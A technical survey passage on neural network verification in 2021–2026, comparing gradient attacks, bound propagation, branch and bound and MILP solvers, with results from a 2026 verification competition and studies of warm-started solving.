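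## Coverage and cost when attacks and exact search are combined, 2021 to 2026

Even a verifier without bugs leaves some inputs undecided because it runs out of time. Most current tools therefore run a short gradient attack first, then compute fast bounds, then use branch and bound. They use the MIP solver only for small networks and selected cases. Vidal and Ferry report that all the top tools in recent editions of the annual verification competition combine bound propagation with branch and bound, as beta-CROWN did in 2021.

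### From the cheapest stage to the most expensive

The verifier in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) is a typical combination of attack and exact search. It first runs ten steps of PGD from one random point, maximizing the margin instead of the cross-entropy loss. If PGD finds no counterexample, the verifier bounds the hidden units once and starts branching, processing up to 2,000 cases in parallel on a GPU. On very small networks, if the quick bounds do not prove robustness, it calls a MILP solver before branching. Each query has a time limit of 60 or 300 seconds.

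Other tools use the MIP solver at different stages. Alpha-beta-CROWN, which combines the methods of the CROWN family, uses it on smaller networks after alpha-CROWN has tightened the bounds in the mixed-integer program. Bright, a verifier from the University of Kent, can pass individual cases from its search tree to the solver.

The stages take very different amounts of time. In *E-Globe* (2026), PGD averaged 0.002 seconds over 100 CIFAR-10 cases. On small aircraft-control networks with 300 ReLUs, alpha-beta-CROWN typically needed 0.3 to 0.5 seconds to find a counterexample and 1.5 to 2.5 seconds to prove that there was none. Bosman and colleagues ran a general MIP solver on small digit classifiers, without an attack or specialised bounds, and it averaged 500 to 730 seconds on inputs that turned out to be robust.

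A short calculation shows why the attack goes first. Suppose the attack takes time $t_a$ and breaks a share $p_a$ of the inputs, while the bounds take time $t_b$ and prove a share $p_b$ robust. No input belongs to both groups. The average time for the two stages is

$$t_a + (1 - p_a)\,t_b \quad \text{or} \quad t_b + (1 - p_b)\,t_a,$$

depending on which comes first. Starting with the attack is faster if

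$$\frac{p_a}{t_a} > \frac{p_b}{t_b},$$

that is, if the attack settles more inputs per second. If the bounds take half a second and prove half the inputs robust, a 0.002-second attack should go first as long as it breaks more than 0.2% of the inputs.

The attack saves even more time in the branching stage, where a successful attack avoids the solver's search for a misclassified input. Without one, the solver keeps splitting any case that contains an adversarial example until it happens to find such an input, because no valid bound can rule that case out.

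Each stage also reduces the work left for the next. PGD finds distances at which the network fails, and *SDP-CROWN* (2025) notes that there is no need to attempt a proof at those distances. The bounds then leave fewer unstable ReLUs for the exact search to branch on.

A quick attack is much less reliable for measuring how bad the worst input is. In *E-Globe*'s test, PGD's results were often more than 0.2 from the true optimum, while a search based on nonlinear programming came within 0.005 and returned a value for all 100 cases. PGD's errors matter when someone needs the worst margin, but not when any misclassified input will do.

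### Rules and hardware of the 2026 competition

The broadest evidence on how much this pipeline can settle comes from the July 2026 competition described by Ladner and colleagues. The organisers ran 13 tools on rented cloud machines of equal cost. Teams could choose 64 virtual processor cores without a graphics processor, 32 with a recent graphics processor, or 8 with an older one. Ten tools used the 32-core machine.

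The regular track had 24 benchmarks, 467 networks and 3,373 instances. An instance is one network with one property to check and a time limit. Many properties concern the robustness of classifiers, but others concern aircraft controllers, power grids or database software. The time limits ranged from 20 seconds for a sentence classifier to an average of 20 minutes for a very large image classifier, and totaled 132 hours per tool.

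The best tool on a benchmark receives 100 points and the others receive a proportional share. A benchmark with 18 instances therefore counts as much as one with 1,080. Tools that answer within the time limit earn no extra points for speed.

Teams could see the benchmarks in advance and supply their own settings. The alpha-beta-CROWN team had proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, one of them with outside collaborators. The results show what specialists can achieve on problems they know, so someone with a new network may do worse.

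### Alpha-beta-CROWN and vibecheck

The table shows the four highest-scoring tools and SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that came ninth. "Broken" means the tool found a valid counterexample.

| Tool | Proved | Broken | Share of all instances | Score (of 2,400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 93.8% | 2,344 |
| vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92.1% | 2,279 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79.4% | 1,814 |
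| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 78.2% | 1,726 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 46.0% | 665 |

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University made vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It combines bound propagation, MILP solving and a branch-and-bound search on a graphics processor. It matched alpha-beta-CROWN's score on 13 of the 24 benchmarks and beat it on two. It gave no incorrect answers, while alpha-beta-CROWN gave one. Most of its methods were already published, but Wehbe and Bak think the branch-and-bound solver may be new.

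Alpha-beta-CROWN and vibecheck differed most on binarised networks that recognise traffic signs, where they broke 36 and 22 of the 45 instances respectively. PyRAT, the only other tool to break any, broke one, and no tool proved any instance robust. Khalil and colleagues found in 2018 that gradients are a poor guide in such networks, which still seem to be difficult for most tools.

Alpha-beta-CROWN, vibecheck and NeuralSAT all need a licence for the Gurobi solver. The published counts don't show how many instances the MIP solver settled, so readers can't tell how much it contributed compared with the other stages.

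### SuperSimple: PGD and bounds without branching

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University wrote SuperSimple to find out how many instances can be solved without sophisticated methods. It runs PGD, then CROWN, then alpha-CROWN, and stops if none of them solves the instance. It solved 46% of the instances, even though it ran on the machine without a graphics processor.

SuperSimple found counterexamples for 85% as many instances as alpha-beta-CROWN but proved only 27% as many. On these benchmarks, the more elaborate methods mainly increase the number of instances proved.

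The 85% depends heavily on the sentence-classification benchmark, where each tool broke 662 instances. Without it, SuperSimple broke 345 instances and alpha-beta-CROWN 520, which lowers the figure to 66%.

Overall, SuperSimple broke 175 fewer instances than alpha-beta-CROWN:

| Where the difference arose | Instances |
|---|---|
| Benchmarks on which SuperSimple returned no answers | 95 |
| SoundnessBench, whose counterexamples are designed to escape PGD | 45 |
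| Networks that encode 3-SAT formulas | 16 |
| Aircraft-control networks | 9 |
| Power-grid networks | 6 |
| Image classifiers | 4 |

The 95 in the first row may reflect missing software features or a lack of time as much as any weakness of PGD. On eight benchmarks, SuperSimple broke as many instances as alpha-beta-CROWN. These included 33 from residual networks for CIFAR-100, a set of small colour images with 100 labels. Where alpha-beta-CROWN broke more, the reason may have been a stronger attack rather than branching.

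Some benchmarks have become too easy to distinguish good tools. On a malware classifier, SuperSimple solved 149 of 150 instances. On others, branching clearly helps. Four tools, including alpha-beta-CROWN and vibecheck, solved all 100 of the 3-SAT instances, which have up to 100 variables. SuperSimple solved 65 and got 14 wrong, which reduced its score on that benchmark to zero.

### Benchmarks without the easy inputs

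Some benchmarks contain few or no inputs that PGD can break, because their designers removed them. For the vision transformers, the alpha-beta-CROWN team discarded images that PGD broke using 1,000 restarts of 100 steps, as well as images that a fast bound could prove robust. No tool broke any of the 200 remaining instances, so the benchmark can't show how well attacks work on transformers.

The power-grid benchmark uses perturbation sizes and error tolerances that were adjusted until a simple PGD attack failed. Alpha-beta-CROWN found six counterexamples there, and SuperSimple found none. The CIFAR-100 benchmark excludes images that CROWN could prove robust, and SuperSimple proved none of the remaining images robust. Such selection lowers SuperSimple's counts of both proofs and counterexamples, so PGD and bounds would probably settle more than 46% of an unselected set.

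False proofs are also harder to detect when a benchmark has almost no counterexamples. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, while alpha-beta-CROWN, the next best, proved 123. Nobody produced a counterexample, so ACT received full points. ACT may be better on these networks, but it also gave ten incorrect answers on two other benchmarks, and this one has too few counterexamples to show whether the additional proofs are correct.

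The competition counts some failed searches for counterexamples as proofs. SobolBox samples inputs and improves the most promising ones with general optimisation methods that use only the network's inputs and outputs. If every output it has computed is within the permitted range, it reports that the property holds. Its developer calls such answers "high-confidence but unsound". The organisers counted 204 of them as correct, and SobolBox gave two incorrect answers in total. All but one of the 204 came from networks with at most five inputs. Samples can cover an input space that small fairly well, but they can't cover the space of 784-pixel images.

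### Reusing an earlier search

Finding a minimum distortion by testing one distance after another requires solving many similar programs. Bosman and colleagues studied warm-starting, in which the solver begins with the search tree and cutting planes from an earlier program. They used SYMPHONY, an open-source MILP solver that supports this directly, but stress that it is not a state-of-the-art baseline. Their programs also had looser bounds than those of the leading verifiers.

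For a change in $\epsilon$, warm-starting works because only the right-hand sides of some constraints change. In each finished case $i$, the linear program comes with multipliers $\lambda_i$ that prove a bound on the margin. The same multipliers give a valid bound for any other right-hand side $d$, so the old tree immediately gives

$$m \leq \max_i\,(\lambda_i \cdot d + \beta_i),$$

where $\beta_i$ is a constant for each case.

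Suppose a solver checking $\epsilon = 0.15$ on the worked two-input network has split on the first ReLU. B's margin is at most $2\epsilon - 0.45$ with that ReLU on and $4\epsilon - 0.75$ with it off. Both bounds equal −0.15 at $\epsilon = 0.15$. At $\epsilon = 0.18$ they are −0.09 and −0.03. Both are still negative, so the same tree proves robustness without new branching. The proof first fails at $\epsilon = 0.1875$, the true minimum distortion.

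A different image or network also changes the coefficients in the constraints. The solver can keep the shape of the tree, but it has to recompute the bounds.

Bosman and colleagues tested three small handwritten-digit classifiers on up to ten images each, for many values of $\epsilon$ between 0.001 and 0.4. With an hour per instance and no warm-starting, SYMPHONY proved 285 instances robust, found adversarial examples for 36, timed out on 474 and ended in errors on three.

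Most of the instances that Bosman and colleagues expected to contain an adversarial example timed out. On the largest network, the solver found no adversarial examples. They suggest that this is because SYMPHONY runs no attack first. At the larger values of $\epsilon$, PGD would probably have found adversarial examples for many of these inputs in well under a second.

The effect of warm-starting depended on the pair of instances:

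| Earlier and new instance | Pairs | Time from scratch (mean) | Time with warm start (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both robust, smallest network | 968 | 538 s | 16 s |
| Both robust, middle network | 648 | 730 s | 83 s |
| Both robust, largest network | 164 | 503 s | 21 s |
| Both with adversarial examples, middle network | 120 | 142 s | 731 s |
| Same image and $\epsilon$, different network | 133 | 978 s | 350 s |

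When both instances were robust, warm-starting cut solve time by up to 97%. When both had adversarial examples, it made 116 of the 120 solves slower. This may be because a stored bound can complete a proof of robustness but can't provide a misclassified input. The times seem to cover only the second solve, so warm-starting saves time overall mainly when the first result was needed anyway.

Reusing the search for a different image, with the same network and $\epsilon$, cut the average time by about 85%. According to the study's summary, warm-starting also solved 300 of the 474 instances that had timed out, although the counts by category add up to only 255. It is unknown whether the gains would carry over to alpha-beta-CROWN, because its bounds already eliminate some of the search that warm-starting would avoid.

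### What is within reach in 2026

According to Vidal and Ferry, a general solver working alone can handle MILP formulations with up to a few thousand ReLUs. The staged tools can handle larger networks, but how much larger depends on the architecture and on which inputs may change. The next table shows alpha-beta-CROWN's results on selected benchmarks. The time is an average where instances had different time limits or where only the total was fixed.

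| Networks | Size | Time limit | Proved | Broken | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft control, 5 inputs | 300 ReLUs | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Fully connected image classifiers | 7 layers of 250 units | 30 s | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million parameters | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Residual network, 200 labels | 3.6 million parameters | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
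| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 parameters | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million parameters | 20 min | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Small problems can now be solved much faster. When researchers first checked properties of the aircraft-control networks in 2017, some checks took days and others never finished. Three tools now complete all 186 checks, taking at most two minutes on each.

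VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the transformers, yet alpha-beta-CROWN solved all of its instances. As in the earlier tests on digit classifiers, size matters less than the number of unstable units. Some of the VGG-16 properties are easy because they allow only one pixel to change, which leaves most units almost unaffected, but others allow changes to all 150,528 input values. The benchmark has only 18 instances, too few to show that verifiers can handle large image classifiers in general.

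The transformer instances allow every colour value of a small image to change by up to 1/255. The transformers have only two or three layers and three attention heads, but attention multiplies varying quantities together and applies softmax, which makes tight bounds much harder to compute than for ReLUs. The benchmark also left out images that fast bounds could easily prove robust, so the share left undecided, 77 instances, is not typical of ordinary images.

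The VGG-16 properties specify which pixels may change. In a harder version, an attacker can choose any few pixels, so the perturbation set is a union of many boxes. A 784-pixel image has about 80 million sets of three pixels and 2.4 trillion sets of five. *FocusBranch* (2026) reports verifying 2,799 of 3,189 such instances, usually with a 30-minute limit for each. It verified 99.8% of the instances with three pixels, 98.8% with four, 86.6% with five, and a smaller share with six. On its largest network and on colour images, the bounds were so loose that the method relied heavily on a MILP solver even for three pixels.

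### The remaining gap between attacks and proofs

An attack gives an upper limit on how many test images a network classifies robustly, and proofs give a lower limit. Competition instances can't show the gap between these limits because designers choose them for difficulty. But Ladner and colleagues also report results on whole test sets for six image classifiers. Alpha-beta-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of the 10,000 images per network.

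| Data and $\epsilon$ | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Proved robust | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

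The true share of robustly classified images lies between the proved share and the sum of the last two columns. That range is 66.0% to 72.6% for the first network and 60.3% to 74.6% for the wide version. The ranges overlap, so the wide network could be more robust despite its lower proved share. Ranking them would require settling many of the undecided images.

Alpha-beta-CROWN decided 95% of the 60,000 images, but these networks were trained in a way meant to make proofs easier, and their ordinary accuracy is far below that of the best image classifiers. The 2,994 timeouts alone took at least 830 hours of compute time, or almost five weeks on one machine.

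Kaulen chose 60 of these images for the competition, including many that were slow to verify. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved 27 robust, found adversarial examples for 11 and left 22 undecided. SuperSimple also found adversarial examples for 11, all with PGD, but proved none robust. Even on images selected for difficulty, branching apparently found no adversarial examples that PGD could not.

Recent work has tried to reduce the share of instances left undecided through better branching and tighter bounds. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, examine the effect of possible splits before choosing one, which let Marabou and alpha-beta-CROWN solve up to 57% more instances. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) improves on the bounds of *SDP-CROWN*. On its benchmarks, the new bounds proved more images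 robust without branching than beta-CROWN and BICCOS did with branching and a 150-second limit, so tightening bounds can be a better use of time than searching longer.

The last table compares the methods. Proofs assume exact arithmetic, and the times and sizes are rough guides for one input.

| Method | What a success proves | What a failure proves | Typical time | Feasible size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
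| Gradient attack | An adversarial example exists | Nothing | Milliseconds to seconds | Almost any network with useful gradients |
| Bound propagation alone | No adversarial example exists | Nothing | Up to a few seconds on small networks | Millions of parameters, if the bounds are tight enough |
| Branch and bound with bound propagation | An adversarial example exists, or none does | Nothing, but it leaves a bound on the worst margin | Seconds to about 20 minutes | Residual networks with a few million parameters; small transformers; larger networks for some perturbation sets |
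| MIP solver on the full program | The worst margin or the minimum distortion | Nothing, but it leaves a bound on the optimum | Seconds to hours | Up to a few thousand ReLUs, fewer if most are unstable |
| MIP solver on selected cases, as in BaB-Attack | An adversarial example exists | Nothing | Minutes | Networks that a verifier can already bound |
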